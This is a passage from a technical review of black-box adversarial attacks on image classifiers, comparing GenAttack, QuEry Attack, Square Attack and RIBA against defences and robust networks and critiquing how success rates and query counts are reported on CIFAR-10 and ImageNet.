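The defences made Alzantot and colleagues' attack harder. Bit-depth reduction lowered its success rate by a few percentage points and multiplied the median queries by 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, whereas the same kind of defence reduced the number of queries for QuEry Attack. This may be because rounding turns a small, precise change into a few large ones, which can help an attack that accepts any wrong label but makes it harder to steer towards a particular one. The two experiments also used different networks and possibly different settings, since Alzantot and colleagues' phrase "3 bits were reduced" could mean that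 three of the eight bits were kept or that three were removed.

The success rate against JPEG fell even though Alzantot and colleagues tripled the perturbation bound to 38 steps, a change that is easy to see in a smooth part of an image. JPEG therefore gave more protection than the drop of eight or eleven percentage points suggests, because the attack would presumably have done worse at the original bound, though there is no result at that bound to show how much worse.

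### Defences that change at random

A random defence adds another difficulty because it can give the same image a different score each time. Suppose candidate A is better than candidate B by 0.2 units of log-odds, and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score. With one query per candidate, the search ranks A above B only 61% of the time.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformations, which scores a candidate by its average over many random draws. With 32 queries per candidate, the error shrinks to about 0.09, and the search in this example picks the right candidate 95% of the time. Halving the error again would take four times as many queries. For GenAttack, Alzantot and colleagues used

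$$\text{fitness}(x) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\Big[\log h(x, r_k)_t - \log \max_{c \neq t} h(x, r_k)_c\Big],$$

where $r_k$ is the defence's random choice on the $k$-th query and $t$ is the target label. Unlike GenAttack's usual fitness, this one compares the target with its strongest rival instead of all other classes together. The attacker can compute this average without knowing anything about the defence, just by submitting the same image 32 times.

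The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 against total variance minimisation, a defence that drops half of the pixels at random and reconstructs a smooth image from the rest. It succeeded on 70% of images at a bound of 38.25/255. The median was 5,888 evaluations of 32 queries each, or 188,416 queries, 234 times the median for the undefended network. This exceeds the stated limit of 100,000 queries for CIFAR-10, so the limit probably applied to evaluations in this test. The defence was not tested on ImageNet because the reconstruction was too slow.

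A random defence also changes what counts as a success. If an image gets the wrong label in only 5% of draws, a search that queries it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. Stopping at the first wrong label would record a success for an image that the defence handles correctly 19 times out of 20. Alzantot and colleagues therefore required the target label three times in a row. An image that gets the target label in 5% of draws would pass this test about once in 8,000 attempts.

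This rule is less strict for images that get the target label about half of the time. Such an image has a 12.5% chance of passing a single check, but a 74% chance of passing at least once if the search checks it in ten successive rounds. It's safer to submit the final image another 100 times and report the share of wrong labels. These extra queries add little to a search that has already used nearly 200,000.

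Testers who run the defended network on their own computer can save many queries by fixing the random choices within each round. If the search tests every candidate in a round on the same 32 draws, an easy or hard draw affects all of them, and much of the noise cancels when the search compares their scores. The draws should change between rounds, because otherwise the search may find an image that works only for those 32.

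### Averaging over rotations

An attack can achieve a low average score for the true class and still fail under some transformations. Suzuki and colleagues noticed this in earlier attacks that had access to the network's weights and minimised only the expected score of the true class. Suppose a tester tries two candidates at nine rotation angles. For candidate A, the classifier gives the true class a score of 0.02 at eight angles and 0.90 at the ninth. For candidate B, it gives 0.15 at all nine. A has the lower mean, 0.12 against 0.15, but the classifier still labels it correctly at the ninth angle.

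Suzuki and colleagues therefore added the standard deviation as an objective. Their search minimises three quantities together:

$$\min_{\rho}\ \Big(\, \operatorname{mean}_i\, h(R_i(x+\rho))_\kappa,\ \ \operatorname{sd}_i\, h(R_i(x+\rho))_\kappa,\ \ \lVert \rho \rVert_1 \,\Big),$$

where $R_i$ rotates the image by the $i$-th angle and $\kappa$ is the true class. Candidate A has a standard deviation of 0.28 and candidate B has zero, so neither dominates the other on the first two objectives and both can stay on the front.

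A low standard deviation isn't enough by itself, however, because an image that the classifier labels correctly with the same confidence at every angle also has a standard deviation of zero. Suzuki and colleagues excluded such images by requiring the true class to score below 10% without rotation and below 50% on average over the rotations. Minimising the highest true-class score at any angle would address the problem more directly, since that score is 0.90 for A and 0.15 for B. It would also replace two objectives with one.

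They tried the method on a single CIFAR-10 image, the frog from their L0 and L1 experiment, with rotations of up to 60 degrees either way. These are the results for one candidate from the final front:

| Rotation | True-class score, original | True-class score, perturbed | Label of the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° | 26.8% (labelled cat) | 1.0% | Cat |
| −45° | 20.9% (labelled cat) | 1.2% | Cat |
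| −30° | 98.9% | 0.9% | Truck |
| −15° | 90.6% | 1.8% | Bird |
| 0° | 99.3% | 3.6% | Deer |
| 15° | 99.5% | 5.9% | Truck |
| 30° | 94.6% | 2.7% | Truck |
| 45° | 77.0% | 1.1% | Cat |
| 60° | 70.5% | 3.2% | Cat |

The network mislabelled the perturbed frog image at all nine angles, and the true class never scored above 6%. But at −45 and −60 degrees it also mistook the unperturbed frog for a cat, so the attack accounts for only seven of the nine errors. Any test with transformations needs the same correction, which is easy to make by running the original image through every transformation first.

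The search ran 500 candidates for 2,000 generations. It scored about 100 new candidates per generation, as in the L0 and L1 experiment, or roughly 200,000 evaluations in all. If each evaluation used the nine angles in the table, the search made about 1.8 million queries for one image. That is a lot of queries, even for a front with three objectives, and the experiment can't show how often the method works on other images. It also didn't test angles between those in the table, such as 7 degrees, where a perturbation could fail if the search had adapted to particular rotations.

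### What a defender can still claim

A transformation can reasonably be said to stop adversarial images made without regard to it. This matters if attackers can't query the defended system, for example because they must prepare a single image on a surrogate network and submit it once. Chitic's results with a median filter are good evidence of such protection on small images.

Defenders can also legitimately claim that a defence forces an attack to use more queries, as long as they state the query budget. A service that blocks users after 10,000 queries would have stopped the typical GenAttack run against the random reconstruction, because that run needed 188,416 queries. The same limit would have done little against a faster attack such as QuEry Attack, whose median against every fixed defence was below 320 queries.

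The transformations also take time. Liu and colleagues measured 0.004 seconds to apply colour reduction, JPEG compression and swirling in sequence to a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.138 seconds for an ImageNet image. At the slower speed, the transformations add 23 minutes to an attack that sends 10,000 queries one after another. But the defender has to provide that computing time, both for the attacker's queries and for every honest user's image.

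The largest drawback of these defences can be lost accuracy on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 test by Alzantot and colleagues, the random reconstruction cut clean accuracy from 80% to 40%. Retraining the network on transformed images can reduce this loss, but the attack then has to be rerun on the retrained network.

Suppose a defence reduces an untargeted attack's success rate on correctly classified images from 95% to 70%, but also lowers accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40%. Accuracy on attacked images then rises from 4% to 12%, a gain of 8 percentage points compared with a loss of 40 on clean images. The defence therefore reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than 83% of incoming images are attacks.

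To support a stronger claim, a defender should let the search query the defended system and report that system's accuracy on both clean and attacked images. If the defence is random, the attack should average over repeated queries. The published experiments used older or very small convolutional networks, so claims about current classifiers must be tested separately.

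## Checking what a reported success rate measures

A success rate of 99.5% can come from a strong search, but also from a wide perturbation bound, a generous query limit or a starting image that needs little further search to fool the model. The results that Lapid and colleagues published for QuEry Attack, their genetic algorithm, include enough detail to check most of these possibilities.

### Which images count

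Lapid and colleagues attacked 200 random images that the classifier already labelled correctly, so their success rate excludes images it got wrong. Some papers instead report accuracy after the attack, which covers all images, and readers have to convert one figure into the other to compare them. Inception-v3 labels 78.8% of ImageNet images correctly, so a 99.5% success rate would lower its accuracy to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, a 91.0% success rate would lower a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 8.4%.

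With 200 images, success rates of 99.0% and 99.5% differ by one image. Even 200 successes out of 200 are compatible with a long-run failure rate of up to 1.5%.

Comparing networks is harder because each one labels a different set of images correctly. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and ran their own tests on 100 ImageNet images that all of their target networks labelled correctly. This makes the comparison fair, but it probably removes some of the easiest images to attack. Zheng and colleagues found that images that take many queries under any attack tend to lie far from the boundary between classes. Images that every network labels correctly are more likely to be among these hard-to-attack images.

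### The bound and the starting images

At a bound of 24/255, QuEry Attack succeeded on every image for all three ImageNet networks. But the median number of queries was one, so the success rate mostly reflects the stripes it starts with and hardly tests the evolutionary search. Suya and colleagues saw a similar effect with Square Attack, the random search that first used these stripes. Square Attack's first query alone fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images.

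At 6/255, the typical attack did use evolution, but only briefly. On ImageNet with Inception-v3, the median attack used 276 queries, enough for the starting population and about three rounds of evolution. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the median attack lasted between five and ten rounds. The limits were 600 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on ImageNet, so even these results provide little evidence of what evolution achieves in a long search.

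A paper can separate the effect of evolution from that of the starting population by reporting how many images the starting population solves. Suppose it solves 180 of 200, and evolution then solves 16 of the other 20. The overall success rate is 98%, but evolution succeeded on only 80% of the images where it was needed. It would also help to use the same number of queries on new random stripes, without evolution, and count how many of those 20 images remain unsolved.

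Wide bounds also make it harder to tell attacks apart. When Zheng and colleagues varied the bound, every score-based attack reached 100% success at 32/255 except the evolution strategy NES, which reached 79%. At 1/255 the best success rate was 31%. A comparison is most informative at a bound where only some attacks succeed.

### Medians, means and failed runs

Lapid and colleagues describe their query counts as medians of 200 runs, which suggests that the medians include failed runs. If fewer than half of the runs fail, the median doesn't depend on how many queries the failed runs used, but the mean can depend on it heavily. On CIFAR-10 with Inception-v3 at 6/255, QuEry Attack had a median of 428 queries but failed on 9% of images. If each failure used the full 42,000 queries, the failures alone would add 3,780 queries to the mean.

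The median query count describes a typical image, while the mean, with failures included, gives the total number of queries for a test set when multiplied by the number of images. A mean over successes alone is a poor guide to either.

### Does a random search do as well?

Andriushchenko and colleagues published Square Attack in 2020. It keeps one candidate and works like this:

1. It adds vertical stripes to the image, each shifted up or down by the full ε in every colour channel.
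2. It picks a random square and sets the change in each channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
3. It queries the classifier, and keeps the new square only if the true class's lead has shrunk.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

QuEry Attack also borrowed its schedule of square sizes from this method, so comparing the two comes close to measuring what the population, crossover and selection add. These are the results at 6/255:

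| Dataset and network | QuEry Attack success | Median queries | Square Attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 565 | 87.0% | 449 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95.5% | 741 | 88.5% | 890 |

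On ImageNet, the two attacks perform almost equally. The number of successful images differs by at most two, and QuEry Attack needed slightly more queries on one network and slightly fewer on the other two, so evolution seems to have added very little on this dataset.

The CIFAR-10 results look better for QuEry Attack, especially its 12-point lead on ResNet-50, but the Square Attack figures are suspicious. On Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate falls from 95.5% at 6/255 to 89.5% at 24/255, when a working attack should do better as the bound grows. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Square Attack's success rate rose from 31% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255.

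A more recent result supports this. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran Square Attack on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with a limit of 10,000 queries, and it fooled their ResNet-18 on every image. The networks differ, but the 13% failure rate in Lapid and colleagues' comparison, with four times as many queries, is hard to explain unless something was wrong with the setup. Lapid and colleagues also complain about how much time they lost to buggy attack software. The CIFAR-10 lead shouldn't count as evidence for evolutionary search until someone reruns the comparison.

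Lapid and colleagues report identical results for AdversarialPSO, the particle swarm attack, on all three networks for each dataset. At 6/255, these are 95% success with 285 queries on ImageNet and 94.5% with 223 queries on CIFAR-10. They explain that technical difficulties forced them to run AdversarialPSO on the networks its designers had used, and that they copied those results into every row. The only valid comparison is therefore the Inception-v3 row on ImageNet, where AdversarialPSO and QuEry Attack needed almost the same number of queries (285 and 276). On CIFAR-10, AdversarialPSO appears to need far fewer queries than QuEry Attack, but the two were run on different networks, so the difference isn't evidence for either method.

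### Equal information for every attack

A comparison can also be unfair when one attack gets more information than another. Suya and colleagues found this in a paper on ODS-RGF, an attack that uses gradients from surrogate networks. Its designers compared it with Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of, by first building adversarial images on the surrogates and then running Square Attack only on the images for which this failed.

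| Attack | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

In the published result, ODS-RGF looked nearly twice as efficient as the older method, but when both methods had the same information, the older one needed less than a tenth as many queries. If the images left for Square Attack were of ordinary difficulty, a mean of 117 queries implies that the surrogates alone had solved about 95% of all the images. The remaining images were probably harder, which would make the surrogates' share even larger.

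The classifier's output matters at least as much. Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes, yet Suya and colleagues found just one earlier attack designed for that case. Attacks that use full scores have nearly perfect success at 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack they cite reaches 20%. A success rate measured with full scores is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a service that returns only labels.

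They also recommend measuring how long an attack takes to run on the attacker's own computer. In one of their label-only tests, a method based on Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often than a simple search called RayS when few queries were allowed, but RayS succeeded more often when both had the same running time. When the classifier returned full scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian method on both measures.

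### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the best-known way to make a network itself more robust. In each training step, the program attacks the current version of the network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\kappa)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,\kappa\big)\Big],$$

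where $L$ is the training loss, $\kappa$ is the true label and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Roith and colleagues stress that the attacks have to adapt as the network changes. A fixed set of adversarial images would only teach the network to handle those images.

Adversarial training uses a particular perturbation bound, ε. Training at ε = 8/255 gives no reason to expect much resistance to attacks at 16/255, so readers need to know both the training bound and the attack bound to interpret a test result.

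Lapid and colleagues attacked one robust network for each dataset:

| Network | Bound | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 12/255 | 98.0% | 98 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 6/255 | 93.5% | 1,187 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 18/255 | 94.5% | 156 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 12/255 | 85.0% | 487 |

They conclude that QuEry Attack breaks these strongly defended models, but they don't give the training bounds. Both networks come from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, whose standard L∞ bounds are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. If the two networks follow that standard, all four tests allowed changes 1.5 to 3 times as large as the training was meant to cover. In that case, the results show that the protection doesn't extend far beyond the training bound, but they don't show that the defence fails at what it was designed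 to do.

The training still slowed the attack. At 6/255 on ImageNet, the median was 1,187 queries, compared with 77 to 276 on ordinary networks. At 12/255 on CIFAR-10, it was 487, compared with 20 to 96.

The choice of images may have raised the success rates a little. Lapid and colleagues reused the 200 images from their earlier tests, and don't mention checking that the robust networks labelled them correctly. Any image that a robust network already mislabelled would count as an immediate success. If the CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 20 of the 200 before the attack, the true success rate at 12/255 would be 150 out of 180, or 83.3% instead of 85.0%. The error is small here because most attacks succeeded anyway. For an attack that really succeeds on 18% of correctly labelled images, counting the same 20 images as successes would raise the reported rate to 26%.

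Krone and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning attack, RIBA, on WideResNet-82-8, a recent robust CIFAR-10 network, and stayed within its training bound of 8/255. RIBA and the gradient attack PGD, which ran for 10,000 steps, each succeeded on 18 of 100 images. With so few images, the long-run rate could be from about 12% to 27%. The two attacks may have fooled different images, in which case the network is vulnerable on more than 18 of the 100.

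In the same test, averaging over only the successes gives a misleadingly low query count. RIBA's mean was 1,117 queries over its 18 successes, but it rises to about 8,400 when the 82 failures are included at 10,000 queries each.

CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Meunier and colleagues used, fooled an older robust CIFAR-10 network on 40.2% of images at a bound of 8/256. The difference between 40% and 18% is probably due more to better training methods than to the attacks, but nobody has run both attacks on the same network.

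### Reinforcement learning and vision transformers

RIBA, one of the newest black-box attacks, is closer in design to an evolution strategy than its name suggests. It stores a mean and a standard deviation for each value in the perturbation and draws each new perturbation from these distributions, as an evolution strategy with a diagonal covariance matrix does. It differs in how it updates the means and deviations. RIBA trains a very small network, the critic, to predict how well a perturbation will score. It then adjusts the distributions 120 times per query to raise the predicted score, without further queries to the classifier. This uses each classifier output many times but requires more computation from the attacker.

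The score is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus the log-probability of the true class. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, RIBA needed a mean of 579 queries without the logarithms and 107 with them. Increasing the number of adjustments per query from 20 to 120 reduced the mean only from 120 to 107. The choice of score mattered much more than the number of adjustments, and a population search that ranks candidates by raw probabilities might also gain from using logarithms.

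Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack on three networks, including ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Query counts cover successes only.

| Network | Bound | Square Attack: success, mean, median | RIBA: success, mean, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 100%, 147, 67 | 100%, 107, 50 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 12.75/255 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.2%, 239, 66 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 12.75/255 | 99.9%, 204, 102 | 100%, 311, 79 |

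RIBA's clearest win is on ResNet-18, the network on which Krone and colleagues tuned its settings. They ran Square Attack with its recommended settings. A fair test would tune both attacks on one network and compare them on another. The two ImageNet rows come close to this, and their results are mixed.

On the transformer, the ranking depends on whether queries are compared by median or mean. Krone and colleagues highlight RIBA's median, which is 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, but RIBA's mean is 52% higher. Someone attacking a single image might still choose RIBA, but testing 1,000 images would take about 311,000 queries with RIBA and 204,000 with Square Attack. On Inception-v3, counting each failed attack as 10,000 queries widens Square Attack's lead in the mean from 18 queries to about 57.

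Square Attack's median is three times as high on the transformer as on Inception-v3, although its mean is slightly lower. Krone and colleagues think that the starting pattern, which Square Attack's designers chose for convolutional networks, works less well on transformers. The figures fit this explanation, since a weaker start would mainly slow the attack on easy images. Submitting only the starting stripes to both networks would test it.

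It is less clear whether transformers are harder to attack overall. Zheng and colleagues divided the mean number of queries by the success rate, so a higher figure means a harder target. By this measure, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T were harder than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most attacks. ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, which suggests that the transformer design isn't the only reason. But the same calculation on Krone and colleagues' figures for Square Attack gives 204 for ViT-B/16 and 222 for Inception-v3, which makes the transformer slightly easier to attack.

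### How population search compares now

Krone and colleagues didn't test a genetic algorithm or a particle swarm, and Zheng and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include either among its score-based attacks. The benchmark does include NES, but NES is a weak representative of population search, reaching only 79% at the widest bound. Square Attack is therefore the best available link between the older population searches and the newer attacks.

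On Inception-v3 with ImageNet images, Square Attack's median was 32 queries in the test by Lapid and colleagues at a bound of 12/255, and 31 in the test by Krone and colleagues at 12.75/255. These medians are close enough to allow a rough comparison between QuEry Attack's median of 22 and RIBA's 66. However, most of QuEry Attack's advantage at this bound comes from its starting stripes. The consensus swarm came close to Square Attack only when the swarm used random squares.

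The best population searches are therefore about as good as Square Attack on convolutional networks, but no sound evidence shows that they are better. An attacker who has a surrogate network should still prefer the attacks that use one. Square Attack's higher median on the transformer also suggests that QuEry Attack's stripes would help less there.

Population searches can send a whole generation of candidates to the classifier at once, which saves time when each call is slow. Krone and colleagues describe batching for a single image as unique to RIBA, but QuEry Attack's 70 candidates don't depend on each other's scores either, so they could be batched too. Sending 64 perturbations at a time reduced RIBA's calls from 107 to 13 but raised its total queries to about 830.

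### A short checklist

- Count the images, and turn any difference in success rates into a number of images.
- Make sure the network under attack labelled every image correctly beforehand, including any robust or defended version of it.
- Find the perturbation bound and the query limit. For a robust network, compare the bound with the one used in training.
- Look for the share of images that the first query or the starting population solved.
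- Check whether the query count is a mean or a median, and add the failed runs back in if the paper left them out.
- Look for Square Attack on the same images, with the same limits and the same information. If its success rate falls as the bound grows, don't trust the comparison.
- Watch for identical figures in several rows, and for settings tuned on the network where the new attack wins.

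## Comparing results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Some attacks succeed less often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and others succeed more often. The success rate of AdversarialPSO, the particle swarm attack, was 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 82.0% on ImageNet. For QuEry Attack, the genetic algorithm that starts from stripes, it was 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 99.5% on ImageNet. But much else differed between the tests, including the network, the number of queries and what the limit on the perturbation meant in practice.

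### The published results

These are the main pairs of results on undefended networks. The "small network" is a convolutional network with about 80% accuracy that several attack papers use.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Limit on the change | Query limit, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, Kaggle images | 68.4% (three networks, 500 images each) | 16.0% (AlexNet, 150 images) | One pixel, any colour | Nine searches of 40,000 / 40,000 |
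| One pixel, original images | 22.6% to 35.2% (three networks, 500 images) | 16.0% (same test) | One pixel, any colour | 40,000 / 40,000 |
| AdversarialPSO | 99.6% (small network, 1,000 images) | 82.0% (Inception-v3, 150 images) | Bound that doubles when the search stalls | Stops after 20 rounds without progress |
| AdversarialPSO, rerun | 94.5% (its designers' network, 200 images) | 95.0% (Inception-v3, 200 images) | 6/255 | 42,000 / 84,000 |
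| ZOO | 100% (small network) | 88.9% (Inception-v3) | No bound, but it minimises L2 size | Used 128,000 / 1,280,000 |
| GenAttack | 96.5% (small network, 1,000 images) | 100% (Inception-v3, 100 images) | 12.75/255 | 100,000 / 1,000,000 |
| GenAttack, rerun | 98.1% (small network) | 74.7% (Inception-v3) | Designers' settings | Designers' settings / 30,000 |
| QuEry Attack | 91.0% (Inception-v3, 200 images) | 99.5% (Inception-v3, 200 images) | 6/255 | 42,000 / 84,000 |

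Su and colleagues ran the one-pixel tests, Alzantot and colleagues ran the first GenAttack test, and Lapid and colleagues ran the two tests at 6/255. The other rows come from Mosli and colleagues. The first GenAttack test was targeted, since GenAttack aims for a chosen label. Mosli and colleagues compared their rerun with untargeted attacks but don't mention changing GenAttack, so the rerun may have been targeted too.

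Chance can't explain the drop in AdversarialPSO's success rate from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, or the rise in QuEry Attack's. AdversarialPSO's 82% on 150 ImageNet images has a 95% interval of about 75% to 87%, far below its 99.6% on CIFAR-10. QuEry Attack failed on 18 of 200 CIFAR-10 images and one of 200 ImageNet images, which puts the true difference between 4 and 13 points. GenAttack's gain is less certain. Even if its failure rate on ImageNet were 3.5%, as on CIFAR-10, it would succeed on all 100 images about 3% of the time.

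The two ImageNet tests of AdversarialPSO also gave different success rates on the same network, 82% and 95%, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. The higher rate came from the test with a fixed bound, even though the original attack could widen its bound. The released code or its settings may have changed after the 2019 paper. Since two tests of the same attack on the same network differed by 13 points, it is risky to attribute an 18-point drop to the dataset.

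The evolutionary attack in Chitic's thesis did almost equally well on both datasets. Its success rate was 98% over 4,500 targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, and 96.8% over 1,000 targeted attacks on ten networks with 100 ImageNet images. The standards for success probably differed. The CIFAR-10 attacks had to reach a score of 0.95 for the target label, while the ImageNet attacks only had to be "good enough", in the thesis's words.

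Williams and Li attacked 1,000 images from each dataset for each network. They allowed 150 changed pixels and 5,000 queries on ImageNet, compared with 24 pixels and 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10. Relative to image size, the ImageNet limits are much smaller, at about 0.3% of the pixels instead of 2.3%, and one query per 30 colour values instead of one per three. It isn't obvious which set-up is more generous, so a difference in success rates between them would be hard to interpret.

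### Two sets of CIFAR-10 images

The most quoted comparison for the one-pixel attack is between its success rates of 68.36% on CIFAR-10 and 16.04% on ImageNet. The first figure is an average over three networks, using images from a 300,000-image test set released by Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Su and colleagues found that this set included duplicates and images that had been rotated, clipped, blurred or given a few random bad pixels.

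They later repeated the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

| Network | Kaggle images | Original images |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% |

The average on the original CIFAR-10 images is 29.7%, which reduces the gap to ImageNet from 52 points to 14. The choice of CIFAR-10 images therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the 52-point gap.

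Su and colleagues kept misclassified images in the first CIFAR-10 test and removed them from the second, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. AllConv had an accuracy of 86.9%, so even if every misclassified image had counted as a success, a success rate of 22.6% on the rest would give a total of about 33%, less than half of the 68.7% on the Kaggle images.

The altered images probably matter more. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the original images, which makes the attack harder. A random search supports this. It fooled AllConv on 49.7% of the Kaggle images by changing one random pixel at a time, more than twice the rate that differential evolution reached on the original ones. (The paper gives the length of the random search both as 100 tries and as 80,000 evaluations, so it isn't clear how hard it tried.)

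The attack also ran nine searches per image in the Kaggle test, one for each wrong label, but only one in the ImageNet test. Su and colleagues tried both methods on the original images. Nine targeted searches, each shorter than before, fooled the three networks on 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3% of the images. A single untargeted search fooled them on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. The number of searches therefore seems to make little difference.

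They also removed one layer from each of two networks between the tests. They mention no change to VGG16, but its rate still fell by half.

The remaining 14 points are also uncertain, because the ImageNet figure comes from only 150 images and has a 95% interval of about 11% to 23%, which just includes AllConv's 22.6%. But in 2025 Roith and colleagues ran one-pixel tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and got similar rates with differential evolution, 15.4% on AlexNet and 11.1% on VGG-16. For VGG networks, the rate falls from 31.4% on CIFAR-10 to 11.1% on ImageNet. A real gap probably remains after correcting for the Kaggle images.

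### What the same limit means on a larger image

One pixel is 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image and 1/51,529 of an ImageNet image at 227×227. To change the same share of the larger image, the attack would have to alter about 50 pixels.

A fixed L∞ bound allows a larger total change in larger images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 6/255 allows an L2 change of up to $\frac{6}{255}\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values. For colour images, that maximum is 1.3 at 32×32, 9.1 at 224×224 and 12.2 at 299×299, the input size of Inception-v3.

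A thought experiment shows how much these differences matter even when the pictures stay the same. Enlarge every CIFAR-10 image to 224×224 by repeating each pixel in a 7×7 block. Then put a layer in front of the CIFAR-10 network that averages each block back to one pixel. The combined network classifies every enlarged image exactly as the original network classified the small one. How easy it is to attack depends on the limit:

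- Under an L∞ bound, nothing changes. An attacker can repeat any small perturbation across the blocks, and the average change in a block can never exceed the bound.
- The smallest L2 size that fools the network becomes seven times as large, because the attacker has to repeat each change 49 times and $\sqrt{49} = 7$.
- Changing one pixel moves the average of its block by at most 1/49 of the full range, or about 5 steps, so a one-pixel attack has almost no effect.

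The published results mostly follow this pattern, even though ImageNet networks do more than average blocks and real photographs contain detail that an enlarged CIFAR-10 image lacks. The one-pixel attack did worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, while QuEry Attack and the first GenAttack test, which used the same L∞ bound on both datasets, did at least as well on ImageNet.

A fixed L2 limit may also help explain weaker results on ImageNet. Roith and colleagues limited the L2 size of the change to 3 on both datasets, and their consensus swarm did far worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, a change of that size shifts each colour value by 13.8 steps out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image, but by only 1.5 steps on a 299×299 image. The limit can't be the only cause, because a simpler search in the same comparison did much better on ImageNet.

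The thought experiment also bears on Goodfellow and colleagues' older theory that networks are sensitive to small perturbations because they behave almost linearly and have many inputs, so that tiny changes add up. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images multiplies the number of inputs by 49 but doesn't change vulnerability under an L∞ bound, because each input has 1/49 of its former influence. More inputs make a network easier to attack only if their individual influence shrinks more slowly than their number grows. Su and colleagues object to the theory on different grounds, arguing that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough, so small changes don't need to add up over many values.

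Lapid and colleagues note that their attack becomes less visible at higher resolution, so the same L∞ bound of 6/255 probably limits visible changes more strictly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### A failed search or a robust image?

The lower success rates on ImageNet could mean that adversarial examples are rarer there or that the searches failed to find them. For Inception-v3, the evidence suggests that the searches failed. On that network, QuEry Attack found an adversarial example within 6/255 for 199 of 200 images, while AdversarialPSO failed on 18% of its images. On CIFAR-10, AdversarialPSO started with a bound of 12.75/255 and doubled it whenever the search stalled. If its ImageNet bound was similar, nearly all the images it failed on must have had adversarial examples within that bound.

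The perturbation sizes that Mosli and colleagues report fit this explanation. The third and fourth columns show the root-mean-square change per value in 8-bit steps, calculated by dividing the L2 size by $\sqrt{n}$ and converting the result.

| Attack | Mean L2 size, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | Change per value, CIFAR-10 | Change per value, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialPSO | 1.41 / 3.83 | 6.5 steps | 1.9 steps |
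| GenAttack, rerun | 1.37 / 4.56 | 6.3 steps | 2.2 steps |
| ZOO | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.9 steps | 0.6 steps |

When these attacks succeeded on ImageNet, they needed a larger total perturbation than on CIFAR-10 but a smaller change to each value. The averages exclude failed attacks, which may have needed larger perturbations, but they provide no evidence that ImageNet images require stronger changes.

Alzantot and colleagues also ran a gradient attack with full access to the weights. It succeeded on every image from both datasets at a similar L∞ size. So at a bound near 12.75/255, the success rate of a black-box attack on these two networks depends mainly on how well it searches. This may not apply to QuEry Attack's 18 failures on CIFAR-10, which occurred at half that bound and on a different network.

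### Variables and queries

GenAttack offers the best evidence on how the number of variables affects a search, because Alzantot and colleagues tested two versions of it on ImageNet. The plain version used a separate variable for each colour value, as on CIFAR-10. The improved version searched for a smaller perturbation, presumably of 96×96 pixels, and enlarged it to the size of the image.

| Test | Variables | Median queries | Queries per variable |
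|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 804 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, plain version | 268,203 | 97,493 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, improved version | 27,648 | 11,081 | 0.40 |

The number of variables differs by a factor of 87, but the number of queries per variable stays between 0.26 and 0.40. The number of queries seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables, even when the images and the network stay the same, as in the last two rows. This is only a rough pattern because it is based on three points. The attacks also differed in other ways. The improved version reduced its mutation rate during the search, and the ImageNet attacks had to reach one of 999 wrong labels instead of one of nine.

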